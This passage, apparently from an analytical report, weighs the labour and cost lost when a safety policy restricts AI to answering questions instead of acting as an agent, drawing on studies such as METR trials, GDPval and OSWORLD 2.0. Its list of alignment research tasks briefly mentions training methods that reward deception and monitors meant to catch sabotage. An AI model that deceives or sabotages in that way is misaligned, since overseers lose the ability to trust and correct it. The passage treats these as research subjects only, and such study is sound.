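How long people take depends on things that have nothing to do with the AI, such as their skill and how well they know the code. A test that leaves out their labour avoids this problem and is easy to repeat. It also isolates one of Branwen's two reasons for expecting agents to win, which is that acting helps a system find better solutions. Such a test measures how much capability the model loses, but only if graders score the output before anyone repairs it. Otherwise, the programmer's repairs count as the machine's success. The test also can't predict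 whether customers would leave.

A customer pays for programmers and computing from the same budget, so pricing people's hours shows how much more the restricted system would cost them. In the web shop, wages make up 99% of the restricted system's cost and 95% of the agent's, so doubling the agent's computing would raise its total cost only from $21 to $22. The agent is cheaper at any wage above $2.25 an hour. The hourly rate is hard to choose, because a company's best programmer costs it more than their salary if they would otherwise have worked on something more valuable.

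Some labour can't be hired at short notice. A laboratory with ten researchers who understand a safety problem can't hire another ten by next month, so it needs to know how much those ten could achieve with each system. An evaluator can measure this by fixing people's hours and comparing their output, without putting a wage on their time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that used this method. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each of them eight hours of active time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those using Opus 4.6, which is 1.8 times as fast.

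The same design could compare an agent with a restricted system, although one task provides little evidence about other kinds of work. The rule doesn't limit computing, so a participant might run ten agents at once. The experimenter should therefore report the computing bill next to the result.

The argument for leaving oversight out of the count is that a responsible user would check an agent's work too, so the time spent checking isn't a loss caused by the restriction. Companies do seem to spend a good deal of time checking agents' work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied software work at 718 firms and found that after firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision.

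Suppose the agent's users in the web shop skip the check and nothing else changes. Their time falls to 10 minutes, and the restricted system's disadvantage grows from 20 minutes per bug to 30, even though the restriction is the same as before. If the experimenter leaves checking out of both arms, the difference is 20 minutes either way. That figure is useful to a regulator who would require people to check agents anyway. (The ratio is less useful here, because subtracting 10 minutes from both totals turns a twofold gap into a threefold one.)

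However, a competitor's customers may not check their agents at all, in which case this rule understates the restricted developer's commercial disadvantage. Oversight can also be hard to separate from other work. A programmer who copies a patch into a file will probably read it while doing so, and therefore spends the same time on both relaying and checking.

None of the four rules is right for every purpose. An experimenter who records people's minutes separately for each kind of work can apply all of them to the same data.

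### Cost per correct answer

Pricing people's hours can reverse a ranking based on c/p, the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) derive this measure from the average number of independent attempts a buyer needs to get one correct answer, which is 1/p. They also include a human expert as an alternative and assume the expert is nearly always right, so the expert's cost per correct answer is the fee. A sensible buyer takes whichever option is cheaper.

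In their calculation, c includes tokens and charges for outside tools, but not the time people spend checking whether an answer is correct. If each check costs k dollars, the formula becomes (c + k)/p. The earlier example compared an answer that costs $0.05 and succeeds 10% of the time with an agent run that costs $0.80 and succeeds 60% of the time.

| Cost of checking one attempt | Restricted system | Agent |
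|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.50 | $1.33 |
| $0.10 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| $5 | $50.50 | $9.67 |

When a person has to check every attempt, at $5 per check, the restricted system goes from cheaper than the agent to more than five times as expensive. The two systems cost the same when a check costs 10 cents, or six seconds of a person's time at $60 an hour. The agent's results might take longer to check because they involve more changes, but each of its checks would have to cost $29.50 for the agent to cost as much as the restricted system with $5 checks.

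A good automatic test could remove most of this disadvantage. Suppose a free program rejects nine out of ten wrong answers and never rejects a right one. Of 100 answers from the restricted system, 10 are right and 90 are wrong, so 19 pass the test, 10 right and 9 wrong. Producing the 100 answers costs $5 and checking the 19 costs $95, so each correct answer costs $10. If the agent's results go through the same program, its cost per correct answer falls to $6.67. An agent that has already run the same tests would gain less, and its cost could stay close to $9.67.

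Erol and colleagues also found that majority voting and asking a model to revise its work rarely improved accuracy enough to justify the extra computing. Including the cost of human checking would make voting more attractive, because a person has to check only the winning answer instead of every answer.

In this example, the buyer has to check an average of 10 answers from the restricted system to find a correct one, but only 1.7 agent runs. If an experimenter treated all this checking as oversight and left it out, the restricted system would again appear cheaper, at $0.50. The experimenter should leave out only the checking that an agent's user would also have to do. The other eight or so checks are part of the restriction cost because they are needed only when the system is less reliable.

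### Review and rework

Few people would keep trying forever. At some point, they would give up on the AI and do the work themselves. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI based on real professional work, include this possibility. Their formulas use four quantities:

- M, the time the model takes to produce a result
- R, the time an expert takes to review it
- H, the time an expert would take to do the whole task by hand
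- w, the share of tasks on which expert graders prefer the model's result to a human professional's

If the expert tries the model once and redoes the task when the result isn't good enough, the expected time is

T₁ = M + R + (1 − w)H

If the expert allows up to n tries before taking over, it is

Tₙ = (M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ)/w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

The same formulas give expected costs when M, R and H are in dollars. As n grows, Tₙ approaches (M + R)/w, the cost per correct answer with checking included. For any n, Tₙ is a weighted average of (M + R)/w and H, so using the model saves time only if (M + R)/w is less than H. If one try doesn't save time on average, allowing more tries increases the expected time.

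On GDPval's 220 public tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's result. The table shows the projected speedup over an expert working alone.

| Model | Win rate | Counting only the model's time | One try, then by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
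| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as an expert without counting the review, but 12% faster after one review and any rework. Of the four models, GPT-4o produces a result fastest, but using it makes the whole job slower. With these review times, a model needs a win rate of about 28% to save any time. All four models are old now, and a current one would have a much better chance of passing review.

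To compare an agent with a restricted system, an experimenter needs separate values of M, R and w for each. The formulas also need an extra term, L, for specifying, relaying and executing, because GDPval's models received complete instructions and delivered finished files. If people try each system once and review takes equally long in both arms, R cancels out. Leaving aside the model's own running time, the restriction then costs

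(L for the restricted system − L for the agent) + (agent's w − restricted system's w) × H

minutes of labour per task. In the web shop, where H stands for the 20-minute repair, this is (20 − 5) + (0.75 − 0.50) × 20 = 20 minutes. With repeated tries, R no longer cancels out, because the less reliable system needs more reviews.

The results depend heavily on what people do with work that is imperfect but usable. The formulas assume that an expert redoes the whole task whenever the model's output isn't better than the human's. When other experts rated the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to human work, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic. If people redid only that 29%, GPT-5's speed-up after one try would rise from 1.12 to about 2.2. But about 3% of the failures were catastrophic, and the formulas don't include the damage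 such mistakes could do.

Patwardhan and colleagues note that they count review time for the model but not for the human professional, whose work would often need review too. Adding a 109-minute review whenever a person does the task would raise GPT-5's one-try speed-up to about 1.20. The oversight rule is meant to correct the same imbalance in studies where only one arm includes checking. They also note that after a failed try, professionals would probably improve their prompts and review faster, which the formulas don't account for. This matters for a restricted system because its users may have to try more often.

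### Students with Copilot and with an agent

Formulas can't supply the minutes that people spend, so researchers have to observe people using both kinds of system. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) did this with 20 students in April and May 2025 for *Code with Me or for Me?*. Each student worked with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions in a chat panel, and with OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs commands. The order was random, and students had 40 minutes with each tool. Each student did the same type of task with both tools, either collecting and analysing data from the web, adding a feature to existing software or fixing a bug.

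Students solved 25% of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent. For correct solutions, they spent an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent.

The Copilot time covers the whole task, but the OpenHands time covers only the periods between the agent's turns, when the student read the results and wrote the next instruction. When Chen and colleagues added the agent's running time, the OpenHands total rose to 27.9 minutes. The agent therefore saved labour only if students could do something useful while it ran, and some participants complained that they just sat there.

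The averages also leave out failed attempts, which the cost-per-correct-answer formula would include. If each student attempted one task with each tool, the percentages correspond to 5 correct solutions with Copilot and 12 with the agent. If every failed session also used the full 40 minutes of the student's time, students spent about 145 minutes per correct solution with Copilot and 39 with the agent, so the agent reduced labour by almost three quarters instead of half.

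Much of the extra work with Copilot was execution. Students spent a lot of time installing the right version of Python and the packages they needed, which took one of them about eight minutes. With the agent, they rarely had to mention installation. A programmer working on a familiar project would already have this software, so the gap between the two tools could be smaller in an ordinary workplace.

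Several features of the study could have affected the gap. Three of its four authors worked at All Hands AI, which makes OpenHands. But all the students used Copilot at least once a week and none had used a coding agent before, which probably put the agent at a disadvantage. The bug-fixing and data tasks probably did too, because Chen and colleagues picked ones that OpenHands had failed to solve by itself in an earlier test. Students could also choose among several models for Copilot's chat, while the agent always used Claude Sonnet 3.7.

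Copilot also does more than answer questions. It completes code as the user types, and its chat panel can propose edits and commands for the user to approve. But students using Copilot always ran the code themselves, so their use of it was close to a conversation in which a person reports the results.

The agent's users may also have left some labour for later. Of the students, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's. If someone has to change the code a month later, that poorer understanding could add labour that wouldn't be counted in a 40-minute session.

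### A chat assistant, an agent and a guided hybrid

People can follow good advice badly, which makes a restricted system's answers look worse than they are. In a study of complex web tools, Hao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Chat and Clicks*, compared three kinds of help:

- A chat assistant in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser could read the page and answer questions about it in a side panel.
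- DOMSteer, a browser extension built by Hao and colleagues, could highlight controls, add explanations or rearrange the page, while the user still did the task.
- The agent mode in ChatGPT Atlas did the task by itself.

Twelve people each did eight tasks, four in a program for exploring data and four in one for training small neural networks. They used the chat assistant in one program and DOMSteer in the other. The agent attempted all eight tasks six times without supervision.

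People with the chat assistant got 91.7% of the tasks right, compared with 100% for people with DOMSteer and 79.2% for the agent. People took an average of 241.5 seconds with chat and 181.7 with DOMSteer, and the agent was faster than both. The study was small, with 48 attempts for each kind of help. The difference in accuracy between chat and DOMSteer wasn't statistically significant. If the attempts are treated as independent, the 12.5-point difference between chat and the agent has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points.

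One task was to find the most fuel-efficient car in a data set. The chat assistant usually gave the sound advice to sort the cars by miles per gallon, but participants struggled to find the small, unlabelled sort button. Some compared only the part of a long chart that they could see and picked the wrong car. A test of the model's answers alone would miss these mistakes, which people made while carrying out the advice. On another task, the mistakes came from checking the answer. Two people accepted a wrong answer because the assistant's long explanation sounded convincing and they found its instructions for checking hard to follow.

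DOMSteer's results suggest that a better interface can recover some of what a restricted system loses. Its users needed 25% less time than chat users, although they still did the tasks themselves. If the safety policy allows the AI to change what the page displays, a developer could put advice next to the relevant button without letting the AI press it. An experimenter who tests only a chat window may therefore blame the restriction for losses that come from the interface.

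The study had no arm in which a person checked the agent's work, which is how a careful customer might use it. The GDPval formula for one try gives a rough estimate of the labour this would take. If a person checks every result in k seconds and uses the chat assistant to redo the 20.8% that are wrong, the expected labour is k + 0.208 × 241.5, or k + 50 seconds. This is less than the 241.5 seconds with chat alone if a check takes under about 191 seconds. The agent could therefore save labour even though it was the least accurate of the three, provided people can reliably spot its mistakes. They may not always be able to, since the study had two people who trusted a wrong explanation.

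### How participants distort the results

METR has spent more than a year trying to measure how AI changes the time people need for software work. Its trials compare work with and without AI, but comparing agents with restricted systems would face the same problems. In the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. In a February review of its trials, METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

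The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attributes part of this error to the developers' inexperience with AI.

Skill and practice can raise or lower the measured loss from a restriction. Someone who knows a project well may need only a good idea from the AI and can carry it out quickly, so an agent would save that person little time. A newcomer might be unable to finish the job without an agent. In the student experiment, for example, nobody solved either data-analysis problem without the agent. People also need practice with the system used in each arm. Experienced agent users who have forgotten how to write a complete question would make the restricted system look worse than it is, and students who have never used an agent may get too little out of one.

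METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. This time, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, running from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

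METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who joined admitted keeping certain tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. The people and tasks that would have shown the largest time savings were therefore the most likely to be missing, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimate.

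The same thing could happen if an experimenter asked people who use agents every day to go back to copying answers out of a chat window. Those who depend most on agents would refuse, or would submit only tasks that are easy to do without one, so the experiment would underestimate the loss from the restriction. Giving everyone the same task, as METR did in its November pilot, prevents participants from holding back difficult work. It doesn't stop them from declining to take part, although higher pay and a shorter study might help.

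Recording people's time has also become harder. Some developers in the second trial told METR that they worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long each task took. An experimenter could instead use an agent's log to estimate how long a person would take, but this assumes that the person would follow the same steps.

Asking people how much time they save is cheaper than either method but can produce the kind of error METR found in its first trial. In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier errors, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven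 people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated their gains.

People may report a larger gain in speed than in value because AI changes which tasks they choose to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but isn't very important to the project. If people with an agent build many such extras and people with a restricted system don't, counting finished tasks will exaggerate the loss from the restriction. Counting lines of code can also mislead, because AI may use more code to do the same job. According to Kwa, developers in METR's first trial added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI.

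Even an accurate measure of lost code would overstate the loss to a whole research project, since researchers do other things too. Kwa uses a simple economic model in which multiplying a researcher's code output by M multiplies total research output by M^β, where β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the model's assumptions. Kwa applies the model to a figure from Anthropic, whose staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half their time, and the new code is as useful per line as the old, total output in this model rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. By the same calculation, a restriction that halved a researcher's code output would reduce total research output by about 29%.

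## Choosing the tasks and their weights

The estimate that halving a researcher's code output reduces total output by 29% assumes that coding takes half of the researcher's time. Someone who mostly proves theorems would lose less, and someone who mostly runs experiments would probably lose more. Any single figure for the loss from the restriction is an average over tasks, so it depends on which tasks the experimenter picks and how much weight each one gets.

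### Why some tasks have larger gaps

A restricted system can do as well as an agent when the question contains everything it needs, as when the web shop's owner asks for a polite email about a double shipment. But if the owner asks why a particular order shipped twice, someone has to find the explanation in a log file. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when the request left out some of the context, as ordinary office requests often do. An agent may be able to find the missing context.

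Whether a task is self-contained also depends on the model. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Many of the problems need formulas from earlier papers, and a person couldn't start on one of them without looking up its notation. Agents without web access still did nearly as well as agents with it, which suggests that the models have memorised much of the literature.

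Feedback from the world helps when it exposes the kind of mistake the model makes. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 43 physics problems with and without tools for algebra and looking things up. With tools, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67, but conceptual errors stayed about the same. A program can show that two expressions aren't equal, but it can't easily show that the model has chosen the wrong theory. Some feedback, such as a customer's reply or the result of an experiment, doesn't exist yet when the person writes the question.

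The number of dependent steps matters because early mistakes spoil later work. Suppose each step goes wrong 2% of the time. The restricted system can't see its mistakes, while the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten. These invented figures give the following chances of finishing without an error:

| Dependent steps | Restricted system | Agent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.8% | 2 |
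| 10 | 82% | 98% | 16 |
| 100 | 13% | 82% | 69 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 14% | 14 |

The gap grows with task length until the agent starts to fail too. On *OSWORLD 2.0*, a benchmark of long desktop tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes and none of those that take more than 163. Models spent less than 7% of their budget on recovering from mistakes. In TheoPhysEval, one agent made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest.

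If results are easy to check, a person can draw many answers from the restricted system and keep a good one. Anyone can check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it into the equation, so this helps both systems. But a test that has to run on the shop's server gives an agent information that a restricted system gets only if someone passes it on. Some results have no easy check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes research-level proofs whose correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

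Finally, some tasks require changing the environment rather than giving an answer. A restricted system can explain how to refund forty customers but can't issue the refunds, so it scores zero on such a task unless a person carries out its instructions.

### Two weightings of the same work

Suppose the agent leads by 0 points on self-contained tasks, 10 on file-based tasks (where the system receives documents and returns a finished file), and 40 on long interactive tasks. The overall loss from the restriction is the sum of these leads, each multiplied by the weight of its task type.

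| Type of task | Gap | First weights | Points added | Second weights | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained | 0 | 70% | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| File-based | 10 | 20% | 2 | 30% | 3 |
| Long interactive | 40 | 10% | 4 | 50% | 20 |
| Total | | 100% | 6 | 100% | 23 |

Both sets of weights could describe the same office. Its staff might finish 100 jobs: 70 self-contained ones of about 17 minutes each, 20 file-based ones of an hour and a half, and 10 interactive ones of five hours. Weighting by number of jobs gives the first set. But the three groups take 20, 30 and 50 hours, so weighting by hours gives the second set and almost quadruples the loss.

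An employer who pays by the hour would prefer the second count. GDPval values each task at its completion time multiplied by the median hourly wage for the occupation. Neither method accounts for the cost of failure, and one batch of wrongly sent refunds could cost the web shop more than a week of clumsy emails would.

The weights also depend on which system people have. Someone with an agent will give it more interactive work, while someone with a restricted system will do that work by hand or drop it. Economists have the same problem when they measure inflation, because shoppers buy less of whatever has become more expensive. Weights taken from agent users probably overstate the loss, because people who lost the agent could switch some of their effort to work that the restricted system does well. Weights taken from the restricted system's users leave out the work those users gave up. It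 is sensible to calculate the loss both ways and report the range.

### Mathematics and physics

The most striking recent results on self-contained questions are in mathematics. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the model attempted. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it attempted, and proved special cases of another 27%. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

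These results are good evidence that one question can be enough for very advanced work, with nobody relaying messages. But they aren't evidence that the model only answered, because one prompt can start a long run with many tools, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't say which tools the model had. OpenAI also published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, and one of the most important results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, didn't come from the standard procedure. The release has no second arm, so it can't show how the model would have done with different permissions.

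The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is a clearer case. According to Scientific American, an experimental OpenAI model worked for two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet access, and solved five of the six problems, which was enough for a gold medal. But Olympiad problems are much easier than open research questions.

TheoPhysEval has two arms, but agents in both could act. In one arm, they had web search and could write and run programs on a local machine. In the other, they could still write and run programs but had no web search. Each agent attempted all 50 problems once per arm.

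| Agent's model | Solved with web | Solved without web |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Together the agents solved 177 of 250 with the web and 174 without it, a loss of about one percentage point. With only one run per condition, a difference that small could easily be chance. Web access also sometimes led to errors. On one problem, Opus used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data the question specified, a mistake it didn't make without the web.

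Under a safety policy that allows a sealed sandbox, the loss would therefore be close to zero. A stricter policy could cause a much larger loss, which these figures can't measure. One of the problems requires a numerical simulation of fluid flowing over a plate, which would be very hard to do without running a program.

PHYRD comes closer to measuring that loss, because one of its arms had no tools. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 32 of the 43 problems without tools and 34 with them, a difference of about 5 percentage points. DeepSeek v4 Pro rose from 24 to 33 and Qwen3.7-Max from 8 to 17, while GLM-5.2 fell from 14 to 13. The average gain across all five models was about 12 points. Zhang and colleagues caution that the two arms also differed in computation and interaction, so the tools may account for only part of the gain.

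A gap of zero on self-contained tasks may therefore be too low. Using PHYRD's 5-point gap for the strongest model instead would raise the first total in the weighting example from 6 to 9.5, but the second only from 23 to 24. A study that gives most of its weight to self-contained tasks has to measure small gaps accurately.

It is hard to find questions that the best models still get wrong. *QFT-Bench* is a set of 75 problems in quantum field theory, and *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the strongest models score above 95% on it. OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. When both arms score this high, a tie may only mean that the questions were too easy.

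Errors in the answer key can also be larger than the gap. Chandra and colleagues marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts regrade leading physics benchmarks and found broken evaluations as well as scores near the maximum.

### Work on a live computer

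No answer can complete the tasks at the other end. In one OSWORLD 2.0 task, the agent must submit an expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, collects receipts from an email account, matches them to bank charges and finds the employee's details in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should do. The benchmark scores the final state of the computer, using an average of 27 checkpoints per task.

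Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks in June. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists 41.7% for the newer Claude Fable 5.1, but that run used modified tasks and grading. With credit for partial success, Fable 5.1 scored 77.9%. OpenAI reports a partial-credit score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task.

A restricted system working alone would complete none of these tasks, so its measured loss equals the agent's score. That loss roughly doubled within months, from 21 points to 42, mostly because agents improved. It doesn't measure how good the restricted system's advice is, and it depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Snorkel AI lists a top score of 47.5% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows, whereas GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3.

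Adding a person to carry out the advice creates the opposite problem. Two people completed each OSWORLD 2.0 task while the benchmark was being built, so a capable person can do the work without any AI. A restricted arm with such a person and no time limit might well outscore the agent. The loss would then be the person's time, and the median task takes about 1.6 hours by hand. A gap in points on such tasks has a clear meaning only if the experimenter limits how long people may work.

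### How tasks get into benchmarks

Agent benchmarks contain large gaps partly because their builders look for tasks that require action. OSWORLD 2.0 kept only long tasks, and its designers often scattered the necessary information across files, applications and old records instead of putting it in the prompt. Builders of question benchmarks avoid such tasks. GDPval leaves out work that requires communicating with other people, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge. The physicists who wrote problems for TheoPhysEval had to supply a known answer that was hard to guess but easy to verify. An average over popular benchmarks of both kinds would mostly reflect how many of each kind people happened to build.

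Choosing tasks because current agents fail them can reverse the result. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks and a restricted system solves 60, with 55 in common. The true gap is 20 points. If the builder makes the benchmark harder by discarding every task the agent solved, 20 tasks remain. The agent scores 0% on these and the restricted system scores 25%, because it solved five of them. If the builder instead discards the 60 tasks that the restricted system solved, the agent scores 62.5% on the remaining 40 and the restricted system scores 0%.

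The distortion is smaller when builders filter tasks with an older model, but it may not disappear, since related models tend to fail in similar ways. Chandra and colleagues avoided this distortion by keeping problems that agents could solve. As a result, the best agent solved almost the whole benchmark on its first attempt.

Weights could also come from records of what people ask an AI to do. Ai2 recommends using such records to design benchmarks, but notes that companies tend to guard them. Many of the problems in its own AstaBench come from requests to its research assistants. Even complete chat logs would have a serious gap. They would omit tasks that the restriction prevents, because people don't ask a chatbot to refund forty customers if they know it can't. Logs from an agent product would contain those tasks, but might leave out quick questions that the same people take to a chatbot.

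GDPval started from occupations instead of usage. It chose nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US economic output, then selected the mainly digital occupations in each sector that earn the most in total wages. This covers work that people don't yet bring to an AI. But the public set contains five tasks from each of its 44 occupations, however many people work in them, so a study meant to represent the economy has to reweight the tasks and add the interactive work that GDPval excluded.

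### A sample of alignment research

Karnofsky and Bengio both hoped that a restricted system would help researchers make more capable AI safe. To judge such a plan, an experimenter needs tasks from that research, and expense claims should count for nothing. AstaBench offers a starting point, because it divides scientific work into reading the literature, writing and running code, analysing data, and carrying a project through from beginning to end. A sample for alignment research could include four kinds of work:

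| Work | Example | What a system without tools can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Prove that a training method never rewards a certain kind of deception | Run a proof checker |
| Experiment design | Plan a test of whether a monitor catches sabotage | Try a small pilot |
| Running experiments | Train the model, fix crashes and collect the results | Almost all of it |
| Reviewing results | Find the flaw in a reported finding | Rerun the code |

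The closest evidence on proofs suggests that the gap depends on whether the researcher wants a written argument or a formal proof. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol lost about 5 points on PHYRD's written derivations but 68 points on the Lean tasks of Arnal and colleagues, where a proof checker had to accept every line. An alignment team that wants formal guarantees would therefore lose far more than one that wants a convincing written argument, unless its safety policy allows the checker.

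Both systems may do badly at experiment design, so the gap between them may be small. Chandra and colleagues say from experience that current agents are poor at replacing a question that is too hard with an easier one that is equally interesting. When asked for new problems, agents also dwell on details that a person might find dull. If a restricted system has the same poor taste, the restriction makes little difference to performance on this task.

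Tasks that involve running experiments probably produce the largest gap. In METR's November pilot, people used AI agents to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and the only way to tell whether a change to such a script has worked is to run it. If each run takes many hours, the relative time loss will be smaller, because both arms wait for the same computers.

Some reviewing needs only text, such as spotting a missing control group in a write-up. But a bug that produced a false result may be visible only in the code or the raw data. Reviewers also can't assume that work is sound because its conclusion is correct. In the study that introduced QFT-Bench, models sometimes reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't support them.

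The weights should come from how the scarcest researchers on real teams spend their hours. In a theory group, they might spend 60% of those hours on proofs, and in a group that tests models, 60% on running experiments. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI limited to answering questions scores 5 points lower on proofs and 40 points lower on experiments. Proofs would then add 3 points to the first group's loss, and experiments would add 24 to the second's. The tasks could come from project logbooks, as long as the sample includes abandoned projects, because published papers leave out most dead ends. The sample should also include a few whole projects, because separate tasks can't show whether a system notices halfway through that the original question was a mistake.

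### Code written and software released

Even with the right tasks, the measured loss depends on which result the experimenter counts. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers one year earlier. They measured coding activity mainly by the number of commits, which are saved bundles of changes.

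Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised commits by about 40%. Adding interactive agents, which edit code alongside the developer, brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. With all three kinds of tool, developers worked on 50% more projects, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%. Autocomplete accounted for about 10 percentage points of the rise in releases and interactive agents for about 20, so autonomous agents added very little.

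Autocomplete can't act, so it is the closest of these tools to a restricted system. A developer with only autocomplete would produce 50% fewer commits than one with all three tools (1 − 1.4/2.8), but only 15% fewer releases (1 − 1.1/1.3). The choice of outcome can therefore change the apparent loss by a factor of more than three. Neither percentage measures the loss caused by the restriction, because the autocomplete data come from 2022 and the agents ran on much better models from 2025.

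Releases are harder to study than commits because they are rare. Demirer and colleagues had to drop most developers because they hadn't released anything in the weeks before adoption. Releases are also an intermediate outcome. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code and decide what to release, and extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that code can't replace human effort at all. In a simplified version of their model with one stage and equal weights, output is

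Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code and H is the human effort available for everything that follows, both equal to 1 before AI.

| Situation | X | H | Output Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Restricted system | 1.4 | 1 | 1.14 |
| Agent | 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited code | ∞ | 1 | 1.26 |
| Restricted system, with relaying | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.95 |

In the second and third rows, the restriction halves the amount of code but reduces output by only 8%. That assumes relaying takes none of the reviewers' time. If the reviewers spend a fifth of their time copying and running answers, as in the last row, output is 23% below the agent's and slightly lower than it was before AI.

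## What published comparisons found and which way they err

Few published studies compare a question-answering product with an agent on the same work. Two sets of results from June 2026 do, and both show the agent well ahead. Harvard and Perplexity measured the lead in hours of work, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured it in ratings of finished documents.

### Perplexity's Search and Computer

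Perplexity's Search product finds information on the web and answers questions, while its Computer product, released in February 2026, is an agent that runs code, edits files and operates websites. People tend to give Computer harder tasks, so comparing average sessions would mix the effect of the product with the effect of the task.

Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, got around this by finding people who had typed the same opening request into both products. They took 100,000 users of both, scored how similar each person's requests were, and kept only pairs that differed in little more than punctuation or spacing. They then sampled 10,000 pairs of sessions from 8,357 users.

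| Average per session | Search | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine time | 33 seconds | 26 minutes |
| Messages from the user | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Cost of running the models | $0.05 | $4 to $10 |
| Human time | 269 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total time | 269 minutes | 36 minutes |

The machine times and message counts come from Perplexity's logs, but the human times are estimates, and they account for nearly all of the difference between 269 minutes and 36 minutes. Yang and colleagues calculate from these totals that the agent saves 87% of the time and, with wages and computing included, 94% of the cost.

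The researchers never observed anyone finishing a task with Search, as Yang acknowledges in a shorter summary that shares the paper's title, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*. The average Search session had fewer than three messages. Some people may have then spent hours carrying out the advice, but others may already have had what they needed or dropped the job. If someone dropped the job, the loss from the restriction is the value of the finished work, which could be much less than four and a half hours' pay.

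### Where the 269 minutes come from

Yang and colleagues estimated the Search user's time from the agent's log. They assigned each kind of action the approximate number of minutes a skilled professional would need to do it by hand, then added up the minutes for the actions the agent took. The table gives some of their figures. The last column describes the work that would be left if the answering system had already written the necessary text or code.

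| Agent's action | Minutes assigned | Work left for a person with a complete answer |
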